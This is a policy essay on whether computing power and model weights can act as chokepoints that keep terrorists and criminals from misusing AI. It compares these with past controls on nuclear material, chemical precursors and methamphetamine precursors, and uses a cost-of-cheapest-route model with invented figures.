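# Compute and Model Weights as Chokepoints for Limiting Misuse by Small Groups

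## What small groups need from AI, and where they could get it

Some dangerous technologies stay out of small groups' reach because they depend on a scarce input that somebody can withhold. Nuclear weapons are the standard example, because a group that cannot get enriched uranium or plutonium cannot build one, however good its physicists are. A chokepoint input is one that an actor must have to reach a harmful capability and whose supply others can restrict.

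The two possible chokepoints for artificial intelligence (AI) are computing power, or compute, which comes from specialised chips, and model weights, the numbers that make up a finished AI model. If governments and companies can withhold one or both, they may be able to limit the damage that a few people can do with AI. If small groups can get round both restrictions, any limit will have to depend on other measures.

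### Who counts as a small group

Small groups here means terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors with few people and at most a few million dollars, who lack a state's laboratories, intelligence services and legal protection. The research organisation RAND (2024) sorted the attackers an AI company might face into five classes, which help distinguish such groups from states. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) kept the same classes. The lowest class is one person with limited expertise, several days and up to $1,000. World-renowned criminal hacking groups and well-resourced terrorist organisations fall into a higher class, in which about ten experienced professionals have several months, up to $1 million and attack infrastructure they built earlier. Leading state-sponsored groups can field a hundred people for a year on $10 million.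 They also have advantages that a criminal gang cannot easily buy, such as legal cover and the power to intercept communications. These budgets are for a single operation, so a group's total funds could be larger.

Most terrorist plots cost much less than a million dollars. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, draws on a study of forty plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 and finds that nearly all cost under $50,000. The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that carried out a nerve agent attack in 1995, spent about $69 million in 2026 dollars on its sarin programme. That puts it outside the definition of a small group, although it was never a state, so a control that stops small groups might not stop a similar organisation.

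Skill is harder to measure than money. Zhang scores technical skill with AI separately from knowledge of biology or hacking, because a person can have a lot of one and very little of the other. People at the low end of the AI scale type requests into an ordinary chatbot. More skilled people run models on their own machines, and those with still more skill modify the models.

A small group planning an attack also has to avoid notice, whereas a state can order equipment and hire scientists under the protection of its own laws, and a large company can do so openly, as a business known to regulators. Every extra purchase, recruit and month makes it more likely that someone in the group talks or that the police take an interest. Zhang cites American data on 272 terrorism cases, in which a quarter of the plots took 20 days or less from planning to end and 98% finished within three years. An input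 that takes years to assemble is therefore a poor fit for these groups, even when they can afford it.

### What a model is, and what it takes to run one

The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* describes such a model as an enormous collection of numerical dials. During training, a developer feeds the model vast amounts of text, and an algorithm adjusts the dials whenever the model's predictions are wrong. The final settings, called weights, encode much of what the model has learned, and a computer can store and copy them like any other file.

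The main stage of training an AI model runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The model's training compute is the number of arithmetic steps this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). After this stage, developers refine the model for particular uses, generally with much less compute.

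Running a finished model is called inference. The computer uses the model's weights to turn a user's question into an answer. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that one training run needs far more compute than one inference, but inference uses most of the world's AI compute because so many people use the models. A small group doesn't have millions of customers to serve, so it needs only enough inference compute for its own work. RAND put the cost of inference in 2024 at less than half a cent for about 750 words.

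Running a model can cost more than that figure suggests. Bengio and colleagues report that developers now get large gains on difficult problems by letting a model work through many intermediate steps before it answers, which uses more compute. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which Zhang cites, models succeeded more often at hacking tasks when testers let them generate more text. So a group with more money can get better results from the same weights.

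Who holds the weights decides how much control the developer keeps. With a closed-weight model they stay on the developer's servers, and users send questions over the internet. With an open-weight model the developer publishes the file for anyone to download, modify and run. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor quoted in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, compares a model to a helper: some companies control your dealings with the helper, and others let you take it home. The developer of a closed model can filter requests, watch for suspicious use and cut people off. It can do none of this to a copy that someone has already downloaded. (Open-weight does not mean open-source, which would also require code and information about how the developer built the model. Someone who only wants to run the model can do without most of that.)

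### Four routes to a capable model

A small group can train a model, steal one, download one or use one that somebody else runs. Each route requires different inputs, which different people could withhold.

| Route | What the group must obtain | Who could withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model | Training compute, data, methods and skilled staff | Mainly chip makers and companies that rent out chips |
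| Steal closed weights | A way into the developer's systems, then inference compute | The developer, through its security |
| Download open weights | The published file and inference compute | Nobody in practice for the file; chip sellers and cloud companies for the compute |
| Use an account | A login and payment | The company that runs the model |

A small group cannot currently train a leading model from scratch. Bengio and colleagues put the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly a hundred times everything such a group owns, and the group would still have to find scarce chips and people who know how to use them. Chips are the easiest of these inputs to withhold because they are physical objects that a seller can count and refuse to sell, while data and methods are easy to copy. But a group that needs one narrow skill may not need a leading model. Sastry and colleagues note that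 some specialised models have shown impressive abilities in their own field with far less compute than the largest general models.

A group that steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. As RAND explains, the weights embody the compute, data and research that went into them, so a thief needs only inference compute and the model's architecture, meaning the structure that the numbers fit into. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights. The hard part is gaining access to the weights and getting the file out. RAND's category for criminal gangs and terrorists also includes insiders, such as a senior researcher at the company, who may have little money but already have access. A small group might also get weights that someone else stole, if the thief sold them or posted them online.

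A group that downloads a model also doesn't have to break in to get it. It needs a machine that can hold the model and someone who can set it up. Zhang puts the price of one high-end Nvidia chip with 80 gigabytes of memory at roughly $40,000. The largest published models, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, need many of these chips, but smaller models do not, and a group can rent chips by the hour. Retraining a model costs more than running it. Zhang puts the cost of a dedicated set of chips for retraining an open-weight model at $50,000 to $1 million, and the cost of large-scale retraining for malicious purposes at $1 million to $10 million. A well-funded group could afford the lower range, but the upper range would take most or all of its money.

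An account with an AI company is the cheapest way to use a model and requires the least skill. Zhang lists consumer subscriptions to Claude at $20 and $100 a month in April 2026. The company runs the model on its own computers, so the user never handles the weights or the compute, and the company can see requests and refuse them. CBS News reports that Anthropic, which develops Claude, banned and reported accounts that had used it in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The bans show that a provider can catch some misuse, but not how much it misses. A provider can also withhold a model from general release, as Anthropic did with Mythos because of concerns about hacking.

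People can use an open-weight model either through an account or by downloading it. Companies other than the developer can host the model and sell access to it, so a customer whom one host turns away can try another, or download the model and run it privately.

### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

Nearly all the safety policies that AI developers have published call for special precautions against two kinds of misuse: cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, mainly chemical and biological ones. Of these weapons, biological ones raise the hardest questions about small groups and AI. An attacker who already has a good model still needs different things for a biological attack than for a cyberattack.

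A cyberattack needs little beyond software and access to the target. Zhang describes a hypothetical gang of five criminals who have rented servers and commercially available attack tools, and who want a payoff within a week. They know how to use AI but know little about the organisation they want to attack. A model could help by gathering information about the target and explaining its weaknesses. Once the gang has this help, outsiders can withhold hardly anything else it needs, so stopping the attack depends on the target's own defences.

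To make a biological weapon, someone also has to obtain a dangerous organism, or the means to make one, and then handle living material successfully in a laboratory. Much of this depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and cannot fully learn from a text. Zhang cites research on past weapons programmes that identifies the lack of this knowledge as a binding constraint. His hypothetical biological attacker is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone for months on less than $1,000. This person is dangerous because of their training and their access to a shared university laboratory. Without the laboratory, they could not carry out the plan even with an excellent model.

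A model might still narrow the gap for people who start with less. Uplift is how much more a person achieves with an AI model than with the other resources available. In a trial that Zhang describes, researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley gave one group of novices several leading models and another only internet search. The novices with AI were about four times as accurate on questions of biosecurity knowledge. That is a large effect, but the trial tested only how well people answered questions, which is where a language model should help most. It did not measure how many of them could have done the work in a laboratory.

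The evidence of actual misuse is similarly uneven. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in real cyber operations. For biological weapons, they report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out, through testing, that the models would meaningfully help novices. That is a reason for caution, but it is much weaker evidence than a documented case of such help.

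### Frontier and fixed-capability targets

Whether an input control works also depends on its goal. A frontier target concerns whichever models are the most capable at the time. RAND's work on securing weights is an example because it deals with "frontier" models, which it defines as those that match or exceed the most advanced models when they are built. A company that prevents theft of its newest weights meets this target even if models as good as last year's are free to download.

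A fixed-capability target concerns one set level of ability, regardless of who has it or when. The developer Magic described such a level in its 2024 safety policy, which Zhang quotes. At that level, a malicious person with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of compute would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. Magic wrote this as a warning line for its own models. Keeping the same ability from all small groups would be much harder, because it would require controlling every model that reaches the level, including old models and ones anybody can download.

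Limits meant to prevent biological weapons should mainly target a fixed level of capability. If a model can help someone make a dangerous pathogen, better models elsewhere do not make the pathogen less dangerous. Cyberattacks are less clear-cut, because defenders can use AI too. If defenders have stronger models than attackers and repair their software first, an AI capability that was alarming last year may do little harm this year. That is an argument for protecting a lead at the frontier, but it assumes that defenders find and fix the flaws in time. Zhang notes that an attacker needs only one way in while the defender has to cover them all, and that experts in early polling leaned towards an advantage for attackers, at least in the short term.

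## How a chokepoint is identified

An input works as a chokepoint only if someone can control it and doing so would stop the people who might misuse it. An input can meet one condition without meeting the other. The best-known argument for restricting compute is mostly about whether compute can be controlled.

### What makes an input controllable

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than anything else that goes into an AI model because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain.

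An input is detectable if outsiders can tell who has a lot of it. Developers train leading models on tens of thousands of chips, in data centres that can cover several football fields. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and anyone building on that scale has to apply for permits and a power supply. A developer could still hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and a satellite image doesn't show which models are running inside. Barnett and Scher (2025) also warn in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that outsiders can see AI projects fairly well only because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, and that this requirement could change.

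An input is excludable if whoever holds it can keep others from using it. Anyone who wants to use a chip must own it or rent time on it, and the owner can always disconnect it. A chip that is busy with one customer's work can't do another's. Hackers sometimes get into other people's machines, but the owner can lock them out after noticing them.

Compute is quantifiable because a regulator can count chips and measure their speed, memory and how fast they exchange data. A government can therefore set a numerical limit and check whether a company has exceeded it.

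The supply chain for advanced chips is concentrated because very few companies can make them. In 2020, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and Nvidia has over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. By comparison, Sastry and colleagues note that each of the dual-use goods monitored by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting states, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

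They rate the other inputs, and the finished model, on the same properties:

| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model (weights) | Low | Medium | Low | High |

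Data and algorithms make poor chokepoints mainly because people can copy them so easily. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. Skilled people are harder to copy, but a regulator cannot measure talent the way it measures chips, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a government may control where people work and what they think about.

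Weights score high on concentration because only a few dozen organisations work at the frontier. Their medium score for excludability is harder to use because developers can guard closed weights but not published ones, and the score averages the two.

### Why control may still miss small groups

Compute rates highly as a chokepoint when it is used in large quantities. Regulators can find a cluster of 20,000 chips, but Sastry and colleagues estimate that running a single copy of a frontier model takes perhaps a few dozen, and they say those computers would be extremely difficult to find. They also recommend exempting small-scale computing from any controls, to protect privacy and ordinary business. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, called for identity checks on foreign customers who rented enough compute for a training run of 10^26 operations. In early 2024 that much compute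 cost at least $100 million, so a group with $3 million would have fallen far below the threshold.

A government could therefore know where every large data centre is and still miss a gang running a downloaded model on a few rented machines. The gang's compute is also physical and countable, but there is too little of it to stand out.

Specialised models are a problem even for controls on training. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield point out in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024) that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. At 2024 prices, 10^23 operations would have cost about $100,000. A small group could have paid that, though it would also have needed the data and very good scientists. AlphaFold is a research tool, and a dangerous model trained with similar compute might not exist. If one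 did, a rule strict enough to cover its training would also cover a great deal of harmless research. Heim and colleagues conclude that compute controls suit risks from a small number of models that take enormous amounts of compute.

### Four further tests

Whether controlling an input would stop a small group depends on four things: whether the attack needs the input, whether something else could replace it, how the amount needed compares with ordinary lawful use, and whether that amount stays the same over time.

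Necessity is easiest to see with nuclear weapons. Muth (2025) argues in *Open-Source Nukes* that the scarcity and careful custody of fissile material protect the world more than secrecy about bomb designs does, though he accepts that this is a minority view. Someone building a bomb needs both the design and the material, but only the material is hard to copy. They also need tacit knowledge, as a biological attacker does. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, describes what Soviet spies gained from stolen American blueprints during the Second World War as explicit knowledge, which people can write down and pass on.

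Model weights are an awkward case because people can copy them as easily as a blueprint, yet the copy works like a finished machine. Sastry and colleagues see this as a serious weakness in the comparison between compute and uranium. A person with a bomb design still has to make the bomb, but anyone with moderate machine-learning skills who gets the weights can use the model without the compute needed to train it.

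The input must also lack good substitutes. A developer who can't buy the best chips might use a larger number of worse ones. Sastry and colleagues say that no law of nature prevents people from training models on linked gaming chips, although in 2024 they considered training across a very large, scattered network technically infeasible. Substitutes are much easier to find for someone who only wants to run a model. If they can't buy a suitable chip, they can rent one, or they may be able to use an account with a company that owns thousands.

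An attacker who needs far more of something than ordinary buyers do will attract attention, but a purchase smaller than theirs looks normal. In 2022 data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so a government could track them without bothering most computer users. Tracking does not help much against a small group, because its order would look like one from a start-up or a university laboratory. Chemical precursors that industry uses in bulk present the same difficulty.

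Finally, the amount needed should stay roughly constant. Physics determines how much fissile material a bomb needs, and better computers don't remove that need. But the compute needed for a given AI ability falls as algorithms improve, and each dollar buys more computation as chips improve. An unchanged threshold that keeps small groups out this year may therefore let them in later. This matters less if the target is frontier models, because each generation of them has so far needed more compute.

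### The cheapest route

Suppose a group can reach the same capability by several routes. Each route p requires certain inputs i, and each input has a cost cᵢ. The barrier B that the group faces is the cost of the cheapest route:

B = minₚ Σᵢ cᵢ

where the sum runs over the inputs that route p requires. Cost here means more than money. It includes the value a group puts on months of work and on the risk of arrest. If the group can't get an input at any price, its cost is infinite. A group that can afford at most b fails only if B is greater than b.

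A group will take the cheapest route to misuse, so raising the cost of any other route changes nothing. If a control leaves one route alone, the barrier can't rise above the cost of that route. A control therefore works only if it affects every route the group can afford. The ideal chokepoint is an input that all the routes share, since adding $1 million to its cost adds $1 million to the barrier.

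In this toy example, where all the costs are invented, a gang with $1 million wants a model with a fixed level of ability.

- Training it would take $40 million of compute, $20 million of staff and data, and $20,000 of compute to run the result.
- Stealing it would take a $2 million break-in, $30,000 for a technician and the same $20,000 to run it.
- Downloading an equally good open-weight model would cost nothing for the file, with $50,000 for the technician and the running costs.
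- An account would cost $1,000 in fees and $29,000 in effort to get round the provider's checks.

| Route | No controls | Training compute costs twice as much | Stricter account checks | Stricter checks and no published file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | $60.02 million | $100.02 million | $60.02 million | $60.02 million |
| Steal | $2.05 million | $2.05 million | $2.05 million | $2.05 million |
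| Download | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | Unavailable |
| Use an account | $30,000 | $30,000 | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| **Barrier** | **$30,000** | **$30,000** | **$50,000** | **$1.5 million** |

Doubling the price of training compute adds $40 million to the cost of training a model, which the gang was never going to do. Stricter account checks make using an account fifty times as expensive, but the gang downloads the model instead, for only $20,000 more than it paid before. Keeping the weights unpublished would also achieve nothing by itself, because the gang would use an account. Stricter checks and unpublished weights together put the model out of the gang's reach, so a test of either measure alone could make it look useless even though both are needed.

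Suppose instead that the price of running a model rises from $20,000 to $200,000. Three of the four routes become more expensive, but the barrier stays at $30,000 because the fourth route is through an account, which uses the provider's computers. Adding stricter account checks would raise the barrier to $230,000, which the gang could still afford.

Even the combination that worked could stop working over time. If the cost of training fell tenfold a year, which is also an invented rate, training would cost $620,000 after two years, and the gang could afford it with both controls still in place. The gang might not even have to train a model, because another developer could publish an equally good one first.

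The formula assumes that a group knows what each route costs, but a badly informed group might waste its money on a hard route when an easy one was available. Costs also differ between groups. Theft could cost much less for a group with an insider, so a barrier that stops most groups may not stop it.

An attacker can also do without AI. If a group could already carry out an attack for $200,000 with textbooks and a search engine, no restriction on models could raise the cost above $200,000. Controls on AI can remove the uplift a model gives, but making the attack harder than it was without AI requires restricting an input that the attack needs either way.

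### Easy nukes

Dangerous technologies do not necessarily depend on a scarce input. Nuclear weapons do. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and later research showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that Szilard had instead discovered an easy way to make a nuclear weapon by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

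Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but persuading other physicists not to publish would have meant telling them why, which would have spread the idea. If the government had closed physics departments, the dismissed physicists would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have found the method independently. Removing the materials would have been about as hard. Civilisation can't do without metal, broken glass would have stayed in the ground for years, and people would have hidden batteries before the police came for them. Glass, metal and electricity pass the test of necessity in this story, but nobody could control them, because an attacker needs so little of them compared with everyone else.

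"We were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard," Bostrom writes. He partly credits treaties with keeping the number of nuclear-armed states to nine, but the thought experiment suggests that treaties would have achieved little if the ingredients had been common household items.

Bostrom also considers less extreme cases, which show that the barrier a society needs depends on the damage one successful attack would do. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort could produce a biological agent that killed billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably not last more than a few years.

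He generalises this into the hypothesis that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes far better at preventive policing and global governance or the range of human motives narrows. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a halving of global output for more than a decade. He argues that nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false, but does not claim that it is true.

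The argument from luck lacks evidence. Ćirković remarks in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that luck is notoriously hard to prove in science. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in a post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts the related claim that technology is making small groups more dangerous, and says he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, germs or hacking. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who looked for a strong trend in damage by small actors and did not find one. If many possible inventions were easy weapons, one might expect the record to show it by now.

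*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) contains the best reply to Hanson, although it is not addressed to him. People usually find new weapons by understanding more about where to look, rather than by chance, so a long period without an easy weapon is little evidence of what the next advance in understanding will reveal. In the 1930s, for example, almost nobody suspected that two pieces of metal, each light enough for one person to carry, could destroy a city.

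Nielsen also shows that much of the difficulty of building a nuclear weapon comes from one input, plutonium. At ordinary electricity prices, the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost about $50,000. The American weapons designer Ted Taylor said that a crude bomb needed plutonium, conventional explosives and a few things from a hardware shop. If plutonium had been easy to make, little else on that list would have stopped a determined group.

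The reply weakens the inference from an uneventful past but doesn't establish how likely an easy weapon is. Hanson's objection therefore still counts against drastic measures, such as constant surveillance, that would be justified only if such weapons were coming. It counts for less when a technology already exists, because one can check directly whether any of its inputs is scarce.

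## What controls on nuclear, chemical and drug inputs have achieved

Governments have restricted the inputs to weapons and illegal drugs for decades, with uneven results. No non-state group is known to have built a nuclear weapon. A Japanese sect made nerve agent when Japan had no law against it. When American authorities closed down major suppliers of a drug ingredient in 1995, the price of the drug tripled, then fell back within months.

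### Nuclear material

A small group cannot make the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that a nuclear weapon needs. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* explains that weapons uranium must be mined, processed and enriched, while plutonium is made by irradiating uranium in a reactor and then reprocessing the spent fuel. Both require large industrial plants that states own or license. A group with a few million dollars would have to steal the material or buy it from someone willing to sell.

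The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, counts this material in significant quantities. A significant quantity is the approximate amount from which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20%. The IAEA warns against confusing these figures with critical masses, because they allow for losses in processing. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, reproduces the agency's 2022 definition. The plutonium figure is unchanged from the previous edition some twenty years earlier, so inspectors can look for the same amount year after year.

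Safeguards work much like a bank's accounts. The operator of a plant records everything that enters and leaves, and from time to time measures what is there. The gap between the books and the measurement is called material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

Suppose a storage site opens the year with 500 kilograms, receives 100 and ships 80. It should hold 520 kilograms, so if inspectors measure only 510, 10 kilograms are unaccounted for. Inspectors compare the operator's records with those of the plants it trades with and take their own measurements. They also use seals and cameras to check that nobody has moved anything between visits.

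This works best for things that one can count, such as fuel rods. Where a plant handles powders and liquids, measurement errors can hide a loss. If a plant processed 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, measured it to within 1% and balanced its books only once, it could be wrong by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. (These are invented figures, and more frequent accounting and cameras reduce the problem.)

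The system has a larger gap against small groups, because it is mainly meant to catch governments that divert civil material to weapons. Each state is responsible for protecting its own material from thieves, and the Union of Concerned Scientists notes that the IAEA has no legal authority over this protection. In the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, the agency's conclusions cover only selected facilities, according to *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* (Nuclear Engineering International). United Nations Resolution 1540 obliges every state to pass and enforce laws against non-state groups acquiring such weapons, according to *Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025), but a state that passes these laws may still pay its guards badly.

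Two fuel rods disappeared from a research reactor in Kinshasa in the late 1970s despite IAEA inspections. The loss did little harm because each rod held only a few hundred grams of low-enriched uranium, well under 1% of a significant quantity. RAND's *Aum Shinrikyo, Al Qaeda, and the Kinshasa Reactor* (2005) describes how one rod surfaced in 1998, when smugglers linked to Italian organised crime offered it to undercover police for about $12.6 million. At that price, a full significant quantity would have cost more than a billion dollars. The other rod was never found, and the Congolese government later denied that any were missing.

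The IAEA also collects reports of lost, stolen and trafficked radioactive material. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, of which 359 probably involved trafficking or malicious use. Only 14% of all incidents involved nuclear material such as uranium or plutonium. Most of the lost and stolen items were radioactive sources from industry and medicine, which cannot produce a nuclear explosion. The last seizure of kilograms of potentially weapons-usable material was in 1994, and most other seizures of such material involved grams. IAEA (2019) counted twelve trafficking cases involving highly enriched uranium and two involving plutonium up to the end of 2018.

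These numbers are reassuring, but they mostly cover smugglers who got caught. Countries report voluntarily, and the IAEA says it does not know how many sales succeeded. In some cases the seized grams appeared to be samples from larger, unsecured stocks. The known smugglers were mostly opportunists with little skill who wanted money, which might mean the trade is amateurish or the police only catch amateurs.

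The Christian Science Monitor's *Trafficking of nuclear material* describes a more serious theft in 1993, when thieves took 4.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian naval shipyard. Locks and inventory records had both failed, and the authorities solved the case because an officer reported a colleague who had asked him about possible buyers. But the thieves still had to find a buyer, who would have needed several more thefts of the same size to reach a significant quantity. With model weights, stealing a single complete copy is enough.

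### Why no group has built a bomb

Fear of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons rose sharply in the 1990s. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) notes that several senior public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with such weapons within five or ten years. Three decades later, no non-state group has carried out a nuclear attack. Control of fissile material is an obvious explanation, and lack of interest and lack of skill are others.

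RAND chose to study the sect Aum Shinrikyo and al Qaeda because no other groups had shown as much commitment to getting a nuclear weapon. Aum had more than 300 scientists and perhaps 35,000 followers in Russia, where its leader met senior politicians. It reportedly gave between $500,000 and $1 million to the head of Russia's Security Council, who wanted to found a university. One of its leaders made eight trips to Russia in 1994, and his notebook contained a question about the price of a warhead and a figure of $15 million. The officials Aum approached would not sell. Aum also bought a sheep farm in Australia to mine uranium but found little.

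Al Qaeda consulted Pakistani nuclear scientists while it had a refuge in Afghanistan under the Taliban. Earlier, in Sudan, its buyers had fallen for frauds involving radioactive waste and "red mercury", a supposed bomb ingredient. RAND suggests that al Qaeda picked its agents for loyalty and that they knew too little about the market to avoid being duped. A buyer who cannot ask an expert or complain to the police is easy to cheat, so secrecy makes an input harder to obtain even when somebody is willing to sell it.

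Two groups are a small sample, and both failed early, so it is hard to say how much the control contributed. Neither is known to have obtained enough material for a weapon, so whether either could have built one was never tested. Aum's scientists had degrees in fields such as medicine and biochemistry, and none was clearly a nuclear physicist. Its leader had also predicted that Armageddon would begin in 1995, which left little time for a nuclear programme.

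Still, the control probably deserves a large share of the credit. Aum had money and contacts in Russia, where nuclear security was poor, but obtained nothing. The Russian officials who refused Aum deserve more of that credit than international inspectors do. RAND suggests several possible reasons why they refused, including a fear that Aum worked for a foreign intelligence service. A chokepoint depends on the people who guard it, and these officials could have decided differently.

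Aum still pursued mass killing after the refusal, but put its resources into chemical weapons, which it found easier to make. In March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. A control on one weapon can lead a determined group to switch to another. The control is still very valuable when the second weapon kills far fewer people, but the number of attacks may not fall.

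### Chemicals and explosives

Chemical weapons have no single key ingredient comparable to plutonium in nuclear weapons, and many of their ingredients have lawful industrial uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, therefore sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers warfare agents and close precursors with few peaceful uses. Each country may hold at most one tonne of these in total, for purposes such as medicine and research into protection. Schedule 2 covers dangerous chemicals that industry uses in modest amounts, and Schedule 3 covers those it makes in bulk.

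The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules are looser for chemicals with wider lawful use. A plant that makes a Schedule 3 chemical has to declare it only if it produces more than 30 tonnes a year. That threshold is reasonable for finding a government's weapons programme, and stricter reporting would burden many ordinary firms, but a small group's order would fall far below it. The Convention's requirement that every member make the banned activities crimes under its own law is more useful against small groups.

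The European Union's regulation on explosives precursors (2019/1148), which has applied since 2021, addresses small buyers directly. Some chemicals used in household and farm products can also be used to make explosives, so the regulation bars the public from buying certain substances above a set concentration, except where a country issues licences. Business customers must prove their identity and state their line of business and what the purchase is for. Sellers and online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours.

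This is a know-your-customer check, which requires the seller to establish who a buyer is and sometimes why they want the goods. It cannot stop everyone, because weaker products stay on the shelves and an attacker with a real or invented business can give a believable reason for a small order. But that attacker has to lie to a shopkeeper who may then call the police, a risk that did not exist when anyone could pay in cash and leave. It is hard to tell whether the regulation has prevented attacks, because bombings are so rare that a fall in their number could be due to chance.

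Aum is a better guide to what a group can do without such rules, because its attack came two years before the Convention took effect. *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011) quotes the journalist David Ignatius, who writes that the Japanese police had evidence that the sect was producing chemical weapons but could not prosecute, because no Japanese law specifically banned making poison gas.

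Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the sect for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They conclude that the sect's chemical programme was even more capable than the Tokyo attack suggested, while its biological programme failed. When he presented the work, Danzig said one reason was that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes a feel for laboratory work that comes from practice (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The biological programme therefore lacked a skill that no supplier sells, though the companies that make synthetic DNA are now another point where buyers can be checked.

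Despite its money, Aum also struggled to spread its chemical and biological weapons and had repeated accidents, as Danzig and colleagues found. This was partly because of how the sect was run. Its leaders did most of the work themselves to keep it secret, which excluded people who might have done it better, and its hierarchy gave people with poor judgement power over the programmes. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), in *Aum Shinrikyo’s Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts*, similarly blame fantastical thinking, ideology and capricious leadership for its engineering failures.

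A more sensible group with Aum's money might have done much more damage, so these failures do not establish a natural limit. Danzig and colleagues point out that Aum kept trying, and that significant failures came before or alongside its successes. But Aum spent many times what a small group has. Its record shows that a rich organisation could make chemical weapons in a country that hardly looked for them. It does not show that five people with a million dollars could do the same.

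The Japanese police pursued Aum laxly, but Danzig and colleagues found that even occasional raids, or the expectation of one, badly disrupted its work. This may be the best argument for controls on common chemicals. If a purchase is reported and police then visit the buyer, the control can help even though the chemical remains easy to find.

### The methamphetamine experiment

Nuclear and chemical terrorism are too rare for anyone to measure precisely what a control does. Controls on illegal drugs are easier to study because millions of people use the drugs, and the effects appear in prices and hospital records. Methamphetamine is an especially useful case because its makers depend on precursor chemicals that also have lawful uses, mainly in cold medicines.

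In mid-1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) shut down two companies that it believed supplied more than half of the precursors used nationally to make methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, treat this as a natural experiment because the supply fell suddenly, at a known date, and for a reason unrelated to demand. If prices and hospital admissions changed sharply just afterwards, the loss of supply was the likely cause.

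| Measure | Effect at its largest | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its original level within four months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Near its earlier level within eighteen months |
| Hospital admissions | Down 50% | Near their earlier level within eighteen months |
| Treatment admissions | Down 35% | Near their earlier level within eighteen months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Down 50% | Near their earlier level within eighteen months |

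Use of the drug among arrestees also fell by 55%, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. Their data came only from California, as the student thesis *Precursor to crime* notes, so effects elsewhere may have differed.

These are very large effects for an action against two suppliers, and the people who stayed out of hospital benefited even though the market recovered. Shostack's *It's hard to change a market* quotes Dobkin and Nicosia, who call the action "quite possibly the DEA's greatest success" in disrupting a major illicit drug. They attribute the success to a highly concentrated supply of inputs, and doubt that anyone could repeat it with cocaine or heroin, whose sources are more scattered. They also find it disappointing that such a large disruption had only temporary benefits.

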